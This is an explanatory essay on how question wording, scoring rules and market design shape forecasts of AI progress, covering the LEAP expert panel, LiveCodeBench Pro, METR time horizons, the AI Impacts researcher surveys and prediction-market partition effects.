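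The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving their real quantiles. Raising *f* by one point lowers the penalty by *q* points if the outcome is above *f* and increases it by 1 − *q* points if the outcome is below *f*. These effects balance in expectation when the chance of an outcome below *f* is *q*. Twice the average penalty over all quantiles equals the CRPS.

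For the last date, the median expert predicted 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Both groups saw the same 19%, so the display alone can't explain the gap. Seeing that figure could have lowered the public's forecasts more, as Sanders guessed it did for uninformed forecasters on Hypermind. People who follow AI less closely may also expect less from it.

The experts' forecast will probably turn out far too low. The best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI review of the AI Digest survey. That is 39% of the way from 19% to 75%, in about an eighth of the time.

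Displaying the wrong number may have lowered experts' forecasts on a third-wave question about work. The form said that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18% for 2030, a 4.4-fold increase over the newer figure, which the white paper uses for comparison. But the experts had seen 2%, so they were predicting a nine-fold increase. If they had multiplied the displayed number by the growth they expected, as Cotra did with AI revenue, they would have answered about 37% had the form shown 4.1%.

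### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

The institute also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

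The experts had predicted what share of votes the rapid scenario would get, but the original report described their average forecast, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this with an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it certainly isn't 55%.

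Her other example is a question asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely has no obvious way to express that.

A blogger who writes as titotal worked through the numbers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it isn't, she still gives a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", because she thinks the panelists are fallible and slightly too excited about AI. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

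0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her answer would be 28%.

That calculation gives the chance that the panel reaches a particular verdict, but the institute asked what share of panelists would choose it. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average share she expects is again 36%, although she doesn't think a share near 36% is likely. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 20%.

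| What she is asked | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| The share choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

An analyst can also work backwards from the experts' average answer to the probability they gave rapid progress. If every expert had reasoned like this one, with the same 90% and 20%, an average answer of 23% would imply a probability of (23 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 4%. With 90% and 10%, it would imply about 16%. The reported 23% equals the experts' own probability only if they expected the future panel to be unanimous and correct, or if they ignored the wording and gave their own probability.

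Many respondents probably ignored it. The description of the scenarios ran to several pages, and few people would stop mid-survey to average over possible votes. An institute employee who took part as a forecaster, but hadn't helped to design the survey, admitted in the comments under Bouchard's post that he had misread the question. The 23% could therefore be an average of answers to different questions that nobody can now separate.

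The institute asked about a vote because it wanted to reward accuracy, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A vote gives a definite number to score against. One of the report's authors also appealed to the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be better than most of its members'. Ezra Karger, another author, argued that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what the other experts will say.

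The last argument is weaker than the first, because a single number can't separate a respondent's view of AI progress from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or may think panelists will choose roughly at random. Titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding questions about the panel's vote that the institute could score. This would make the survey slightly longer, but the direct answers would be easy to interpret.

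By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This fixed the description of the result, but the probabilities that people had wanted the question to measure still couldn't be recovered from the answers.

The institute worded a later question more clearly. In the eighth wave, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work. A person who is 51% sure this will happen can answer 51%, but an analyst still can't tell how much of the remaining doubt is about AI and how much is about the panel.

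The results of this question are still easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% that the vote happens before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. An expert who gave both medians would see only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of the vote happening by 2050. If she spread her probability evenly between 2050 and 2065, the experts' median for the 75th percentile, her overall chance would reach 50% at about 2057.

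### How much progress the "slow" scenario assumed

Bouchard's first objection was that all three scenarios described a great deal of progress, including the one labelled "slow". In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a song that listeners judge equal to a major label's release, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view. The objection would apply even if the institute had asked for probabilities.

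She suspected that this would anchor respondents on fast progress. People often treat the middle option as the normal one, so moving all three scenarios upwards could raise what they consider normal progress. She would have had the lowest scenario describe little or no improvement.

One of the report's authors replied that respondents chose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that extra options would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. These are fair points about interpreting the options, but respondents who understand that "slow" covers stagnation can still be influenced by the examples.

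Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the results were evidence against a large wording effect, because experts would have given the slow scenario much more than 28% if most of them had considered it very ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of wording from one version of a question. If the figure for "slow" had been high, a defender of the wording could also have claimed that the framing had not misled respondents.

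Bouchard is right about the evidence. To test her objection, the institute could give her version, in which the lowest scenario is near-stagnation, to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare how much progress the two groups expect. The author said the institute was already testing different framings within the panel and would publish the results.

The slow scenario now looks less ambitious on software than Bouchard thought. By May 2026, METR's estimates suggested that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, twice as long as those in the scenario. METR's tasks may be tidier than real freelance jobs, and they don't test whether robots can do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Bouchard noted that Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, after the scenario's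 deadline.

### A complaint about a summary

Another dispute was over the summary of a forecast about ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI systems with people at forecasting. In the fifth wave, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on the benchmark, and it published a post about the results in February 2026.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected to the post. It thought that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the post left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells superforecasters' predictions and argues that people and AI forecast best together. But its complaint is about the summary rather than the survey, so readers can check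 it against the full report.

### LiveCodeBench Pro: 14% forecast, at least 33% achieved

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that it had 584 problems when researchers released it in June 2025, and that the best models, without external tools, scored 53% on the medium problems and 0% on the hard ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) concluded that models were good at writing out solutions precisely but struggled with subtle algorithms, and were still far from the best human competitors.

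Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the final result for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems. That puts the experts' median for 2026 at least 19 percentage points too low, and means AI reached their forecast for 2030 about five years early.

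The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. At the time of the survey, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved those three and two more. The reader concluded that AI's overall ability had improved less than the jump in the record suggested. Still, the question was about the best single model, and one model solving everything that four had solved between them is real progress.

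Each of the 15 problems is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% corresponds to about two solved problems. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of solving each hard problem, independently of the others. It would then have about a 5% chance of solving at least five of the 15. If ten such models made independent attempts, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 39%.

Forecasters should therefore predict a record above the score they expect from a typical top model, because the record includes the luckiest result. The effect is strongest on a small set of problems that changes over time, since each new model and each new set adds another chance of a lucky score. Some experts may have had a reasonable view of AI's ability but forgotten to allow for this. That wouldn't excuse their forecast for 2030, because by then there would have been five years of such chances.

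The panel's medians also hide a lot of disagreement. The top quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### METR's time horizon as a forecasting target

Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, but METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum. METR tests an AI system on software tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is shorter because systems are more reliable on shorter tasks.

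If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, roughly the figures for Claude Mythos Preview. Then *k* is about 0.84, and the system completes 91% of one-hour tasks and 64% of eight-hour tasks. Forecasters who confuse the two horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

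In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute normally includes a baseline like this on the form, so respondents probably saw it. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had more than doubled since the survey opened, and was now above the public's median forecast and within 10% of the experts'. Anyone who answered in the last few days could have based their forecast on the new record, as the later respondents to the AI Digest survey did with o3.

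The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months. If the record grew at that rate from 3.1 hours, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of 2026, almost twice their forecast. The question hasn't resolved yet, but their median can be right only if progress over the rest of the year is very slow.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on METR's methods. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. METR adds that its results have become more sensitive to such choices as AI systems complete more of its tasks. The gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is less than 10%, so a change in the analysis could move a result across the experts' median without any change in the AI systems.

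The institute also asked when an AI system would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The next table compares each group's median date with the date implied by its forecast for 2026, assuming the record kept doubling at the same rate.

| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that rate | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
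| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 |

The public's two medians imply that the record would double in about eight months and then take almost eight years to double again. The experts' medians imply a slowdown from seven months per doubling to about 39 months. A forecaster could believe that progress is about to slow this much, but few would have a reason to expect the slowdown just after the first question's deadline.

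More likely, people answered the two questions in different ways. They may have started from 1.5 hours and applied a growth rate when asked for a number at the end of the year, but thought about how hard an eight-hour task sounds when asked for a date. The institute could test this by asking half the panel for the date and the other half for the longest horizon at the end of 2030. If the first half gives a median date at the end of 2030, the second half should give a median of eight hours.

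Even a correct forecast of the date might be hard to confirm. With the same curve as in the example, a system with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours, but METR's current tasks can only measure up to 16 hours reliably. If METR doesn't build longer tasks in time, AI could reach an 80% horizon of eight hours well before anyone can measure it.

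## The AI Impacts surveys: one question put in different words at random

Bouchard's objection to LEAP's scenario question was hard to settle because the published answers all came from one version of the question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 and avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the version they saw. The surveys ask when AI will reach milestones, not how it will score on benchmarks, but they are the best available measure of how much wording alone can change a forecast about AI.

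### How the organisers split the respondents

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third survey, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. The earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 1,580 researchers in that title responded to the fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and whose results came out in September 2026.

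In 2023, half of the respondents got year questions, which asked how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got probability questions, which asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person got the same kind of question throughout. The main question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier round that the organisers kept for consistency.

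A second random split determined which of two versions of human-level AI people forecast. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both versions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

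### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, researchers who answered year questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who answered probability questions gave it the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts' headline forecast would have been about 2040 with only year questions and about 2057 with only probability questions. The published forecast, 2047, gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

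Grace and colleagues note that probability questions also led to later forecast dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, though they give the size of the effect only for 2023.

The difference is already there in the raw answers, before any processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and published the median answer to each question:

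| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For tasks, the median respondent's forecast reached a 50% probability after 20 years with one wording and after 40 years with the other. The wording made less difference to the early part of the median occupations forecast, which reached 10% after 40 years with one wording and after 50 with the other.

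A factor of two is large, but researchers disagreed with each other by more. Their estimates of when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 years away at the 15th percentile to 50 years away at the 85th.

### Every task or every occupation

The choice between tasks and occupations made a much bigger difference. For each round, the table shows the year by which the forecast gave a 50% chance, with the number of respondents in brackets. The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

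| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer. In relative terms, the disagreement has grown. Counting from the year of each survey, the occupations date was 2.7 times as far away as the tasks date in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

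The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor are also in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

When works that cite the survey give a date, they usually give only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations.

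### From three answers to a headline year

Nobody in the survey drew a curve. Each person typed three numbers, and the organisers turned them into a curve of probability against time before combining everyone's forecasts. They used the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that a milestone arrives within *t* years as

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*, from 0 to *t*/*θ*

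where *k* sets the curve's shape, *θ* stretches it over time and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each person, a program picks the *k* and *θ* that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.

Two hypothetical researchers each give the median answers for HLMI. The first is asked for years and answers 5, 20 and 50. The best-fitting curve has *k* ≈ 1.6 and *θ* ≈ 15.6, comes within one percentage point of all three answers, and reaches 50% after 20 years.

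The second researcher, asked for probabilities, answers 10%, 30% and 50%. No gamma curve passes through all three points. The closest fit has *k* ≈ 1.3 and *θ* ≈ 39 and gives 13%, 27% and 52%. It reaches 50% after about 38 years, so the fitting makes this researcher's date two years earlier.

The organisers then average the probabilities at each date. After 20 years, for example, the two curves are at 50% and 27%, which average to 39%. The average reaches 50% after about 27 years, which would make the headline forecast 2050.

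If a third researcher answers "never" to all three year questions, that person's curve stays at zero. The average of the three curves then doesn't reach 50% until about 50 years out, or 2073, and it can never rise above two thirds. If the organisers took the median of the three curves instead, the headline year would be 2061, because the second researcher's curve is always in the middle.

In the real data, the choice between averages and medians hardly changes the 50% year for either milestone, according to Adamczewski. It changes the rest of the curve a lot. With averaging, the chance of full automation of labor reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the forecasts of a sizeable minority of respondents keep the average down for centuries. The median curve reaches low probabilities later than the average curve does, but high probabilities sooner.

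Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful summary. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. The organisers recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, and if about half of the 774 people got year questions, three such answers would be enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski found that the combined forecast barely moved when he replaced the gamma curve with curves that pass exactly through all three answers. This was despite the gamma curve fitting the answers of more than 15% of people extremely badly. One of them gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

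The forecast for occupations still depends heavily on curve fitting. People who answered probability questions gave no estimates for dates more than 50 years away, and their median probability at 50 years was 10%. The headline year of 2116 was 93 years away, so this half of the respondents contributed to it mainly through the assumed shape of their curves. Adamczewski got similar results with several families of curve, which is reassuring, but all of them extend the same few answers smoothly into the distant future.

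His preferred summary pools tasks and occupations with equal weight and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey answers can therefore support a headline year of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116.

### Milestones that can be checked

The survey also asked, in both forms, about 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee, fine-tuning a language model without help, and building a website that takes payments. Adamczewski says that probability questions systematically produced later dates, but neither he nor Grace and colleagues report the size of the effect for individual tasks.

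The clearest published example outside human-level AI is retail sales. Among people who named years, 85% thought the job would have an even chance of being automatable by 2043, while the median probability for 2043 among people who gave probabilities was only 50%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the vagueness of "every task", though it is still harder to check whether a machine can do a retail sales job than whether it can fold a shirt.

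For most narrow tasks, the effect can't amount to many years, because researchers expected nearly all of them to become feasible within a decade. Doubling a four-year wait, for example, adds only four years. The narrow tasks also have no equivalent of the contrast between tasks and occupations, because the surveys described each one in only one way.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, but these tasks could eventually show it. The 2016 survey asked similar questions, and its ten-year mark has now passed. An analyst could compare the accuracy of the ten-year probabilities that some respondents gave with that of the curves fitted to the years that others gave. Someone would have to judge which tasks are "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. The outcomes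 for different tasks would also be far from independent.

### Why the answers differ

Researchers may have no settled belief about these dates and make one up when asked. Adamczewski mentions this possibility in a footnote, saying purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". It fits well with the difference between the answers of researchers asked for years and those asked for probabilities, since both groups were forecasting the same event under the same definition. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and the median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey.

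The answers still carry some information. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labor fell from 142 to 93. Both fell by a little over a third, even though different people answered the two questions. The two groups seem to have reacted to the same news in similar proportion, despite starting from very different forecasts. This suggests that researchers have a rough sense of whether AI is moving faster or slower than before, but no firm way to turn it into a date. Trends across the surveys are therefore more trustworthy than any single predicted date.

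Another possible explanation is that respondents see tasks and occupations as different events. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may forecast when employers will replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The questions also differed in more than the definition. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. But a fear of disruption can't plausibly explain the gap. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 18.3% within ten years and full automation 6.0%. Suppose they all saw the same chance *d* of a disruption that would prevent both. If HLMI implies full automation, their answers are consistent only when

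(1 − *d*) × 18.3% ≤ 6.0%

so *d* would have to be at least 67%. Few researchers can have thought that science had a two-in-three chance of breaking down by 2033.

The order of questions is a more likely explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents were asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group answered no similar questions. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for half of the full automation group.

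The exact definitions determine how much of the gap a difference in meaning could justify, and people easily mix them up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey, Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. If Grace and colleagues had used it, a long gap would have been reasonable, because doing most jobs adequately is far easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply than humans.

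The third reading is that people don't notice that one event implies the other. They had little chance to, since nobody saw both definitions together. Another experiment in the same survey shows how this can happen. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Others gave the probability that this will happen because humans are unable to control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to occur, so it can't be more likely. But its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. With 661 answers for the narrower event and 1,321 for the broader one, a difference in means that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The medians in 2022 were also 10% and 5%.

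Some people may have read the second question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", in which case a higher answer would make sense. Psychologists have also long known that a specific story can seem more probable than the general event that contains it. The phrase "every occupation" may instead make the event seem less likely, because it brings to mind a long list of jobs, any one of which could be hard to automate.

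The organisers also added an example about biased AI systems to the definition of safety research they gave some respondents, but it made no detectable difference to how much priority people thought such research deserved (*p* = 0.56).

Showing people both definitions on one page would help distinguish the second and third readings. Those who had overlooked the connection should bring their two dates together, while those who meant different events should keep them apart and be able to say why. Until someone tries this, the most likely explanation is a mixture, in which the preliminary questions about jobs account for much of the gap. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 survey still found the size of the gap unclear.

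### From distant milestones to benchmark scores

Low response rates have little effect on these comparisons. The response rate was 15% in the 2023 survey and 10% in the 2024 survey, and people working in industry were only 61% as likely as average to respond in 2023. But people were randomly split into groups after they had decided to take part, so any unusual traits among them should be about equally common in every group. These traits do limit how confidently one can extend the results to other people, such as researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

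The groups could still have become different if many people had dropped out or skipped questions after seeing their version, but few did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question people skipped most was a year question about automating the work of AI researchers, and 90% answered it.

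A more serious limitation is that respondents had no reward for accuracy. In 2023 they could receive $50 for taking part, but nothing depended on how accurate their forecasts were, and such an incentive would have been hard to arrange for an event as far off as 2116. Forecasters who expect to be scored might check one form of answer against the other. For example, a superforecaster who answers "20 years" may routinely work out what that implies about the chance within ten. Nobody has run the same experiment on people paid according to a proper scoring rule, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

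Organisers of benchmark forecasts face a similar choice between quantile questions and threshold questions. The survey gives good reason to suspect that the two formats would produce different answers, though the gap would probably be smaller than in the survey. A benchmark forecast usually looks one or two years ahead, the form often shows the current score, and most scales end at 100%, so answers can't extend into the distant future.

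Even a smaller effect could matter. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 60% and rising steadily, and forecasters who name dates expect it to reach 80% in one year. If a different form of question doubled that wait, as it did for HLMI, they would expect only 70% after a year. This 10-point difference is about as large as the one between Hypermind and Metaculus in July 2022. The form of question can't have caused that gap, because people on both sites drew curves, but it could easily distort a comparison between a site that collects curves and one that collects the chance of passing a threshold.

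## Prediction markets: prices, thresholds and answer ranges

A prediction market contract needs a clear condition for paying out, so markets rarely collect a full probability distribution. Instead, the operator splits a question about a benchmark score into several contracts and chooses where to divide the scale. In one laboratory experiment, that choice changed the price of the same event by an average of 15 to 27 cents on the dollar, depending on the topic.

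### From prices to probabilities

Some operators offer a yes/no contract for each of several thresholds. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if the best score passes 50%, 60% and 70% cost $0.80, $0.45 and $0.15. Subtracting each price from the one before gives the probability of each range:

| Best score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or below | 1 − 0.80 | 20% |
| 50–60% | 0.80 − 0.45 | 35% |
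| 60–70% | 0.45 − 0.15 | 30% |
| Above 70% | 0.15 | 15% |

The prices don't show how the 15% probability of a score above 70% is distributed within that range. Traders who expect a breakthrough to reach 71% and traders who expect it to reach 99% would pay the same for the top contract. The median score is fairly clear, at about 59% if probability is spread evenly within each range. But the expected score could be anywhere from 46%, if every result lands at the bottom of its range, to 67%, if every result lands at the top.

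Other operators sell contracts on ranges and pay $1 on the range that contains the result. The prices should then sum to $1. If they sum to $1.10, a trader can sell one contract for each range, collect $1.10 and pay out only $1. Threshold prices can be checked in a similar way, since a contract on passing 70% should never cost more than one on passing 60%. Prices can pass both checks and still be badly wrong, for example if traders have priced the ranges too equally.

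### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggested a reason to expect this error. People given a list of possibilities seem to start by assigning each the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This would produce partition dependence, because the starting probability depends on how many possibilities the organiser lists.

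A simple formula captures the idea. If someone's real belief in a range is *s* and the organiser lists *N* ranges, the stated probability is

*p* = *λ*/*N* + (1 − *λ*)*s*

where *λ* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person ignores what they know). Clemen and Ulu use a model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*.

Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, for numerical quantities as well as separate events. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

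Ding and Feldman (2025) replicated related research by Fox and Rottenstreich in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, and their results suggest some caution about the size of the effect. They asked 603 people questions whose wording hinted at different ways to divide the possible outcomes. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The wording changed people's answers in most of the scenarios, but by less than in the original research, and in some scenarios it had no consistent effect.

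### Does trading remove the bias?

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested market prices for partition dependence. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, 192 people in their laboratory experiment traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided each event's possible outcomes into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another.

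One question was about the temperature in Münster, Germany. In one group, temperatures of 20°C or more were split into two contracts, and the last trade prices averaged 0.354 for 20–23.9°C and 0.496 for 24°C or more, a total of 0.85. In the other group, a single contract on 20°C or more sold for 0.707.

Each group saw three contracts. Traders who ignored everything they knew would have valued two of them at 2/3 and one at 1/3, a gap of 0.333. Dividing the average gap for each subject by 0.333 therefore gives a rough value for *λ*:

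| Subject | Average gap | Implied *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.267 | 0.80 |
| Sports | 0.229 | 0.69 |
| Weather | 0.149 | 0.45 |

These pulls are very strong, but they may be overestimated. If traders paid a few cents too much for every contract, the excess would count twice in the split range and once in the merged one.

The higher price may be the one closer to what traders believe. In the Münster example, the formula implies that traders thought 20°C or more was about 99% likely. If so, both groups' prices were too low, and splitting the range raised the total toward 99%.

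A longer experiment with 456 players, reported in Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, had similar results. Some players traded separate contracts on the Miami Heat basketball team winning 4–7 and 8–11 playoff games in 2006, while others traded one contract on 4–11. Players' own probability estimates for the separate ranges added up to more than those for the merged range, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for the football World Cup. The bias remained after several weeks of play.

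The researchers also examined markets they hadn't designed. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately, but the prices of the different ranges were too close to equal. In data on 6.3 million horse race starts, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran. The theory predicts this because an equal share is larger in a smaller field (1/5 with five horses, 1/11 with eleven). This evidence is weaker than the experiments because nobody assigned the ranges or horses at random. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that other theories could explain some of the four results but not all.

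### One benchmark, two sets of ranges

Imagine that the record on a benchmark is 20% and traders see a 30% chance that it will pass 50% by the end of the year. One operator lists four ranges: below 30%, 30–40%, 40–50% and above 50%. Another lists below 50%, 50–60%, 60–70% and above 70%. The formula gives these total prices for a score above 50%:

| Strength of the pull | One range above 50% | Three ranges above 50% |
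|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| *λ* = 0.10 | 30% | 35% |
| *λ* = 0.45, as for weather | 28% | 50% |
| *λ* = 0.80, as for finance | 26% | 66% |

If the pull were as strong as the one found for weather, a reader of the second market would conclude that AI had an even chance of passing 50%, even though traders in both markets believed the same thing. The pull should be weaker among people who follow AI closely, and with a pull of 0.10 the difference is only 5 points.

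Traders might also reasonably take the ranges as a hint, especially if they know little about the benchmark, because an operator who divides the scale finely above 50% presumably expects the score to land there. The experiments can't fully separate this inference from a failure to adjust.

### Humanity's Last Exam on Manifold

In 2025, traders on Manifold, where people bet play money called mana, could forecast the year's best score on Humanity's Last Exam using either answer ranges or thresholds. *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the scale into ten equal ranges, while *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* used thresholds at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The main source for both markets was Scale AI's leaderboard.

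In late May, the five ranges above 50% had a total price of 37%, while the contract on passing 50% stood at 55%. The median was about 44% in the range market and 53% in the threshold market. The price for passing 75% in the threshold market (18%) was even higher than the price for passing 70% in the range market (15%).

Partition dependence doesn't explain this gap, because it would have pulled both prices towards 50%. Five of the ten ranges were above 50%, so equal shares would have given them a combined probability of 50%, the same as an equal split between yes and no. A more likely cause is that the markets had different traders, and few of them, with 66 in one and 55 in the other.

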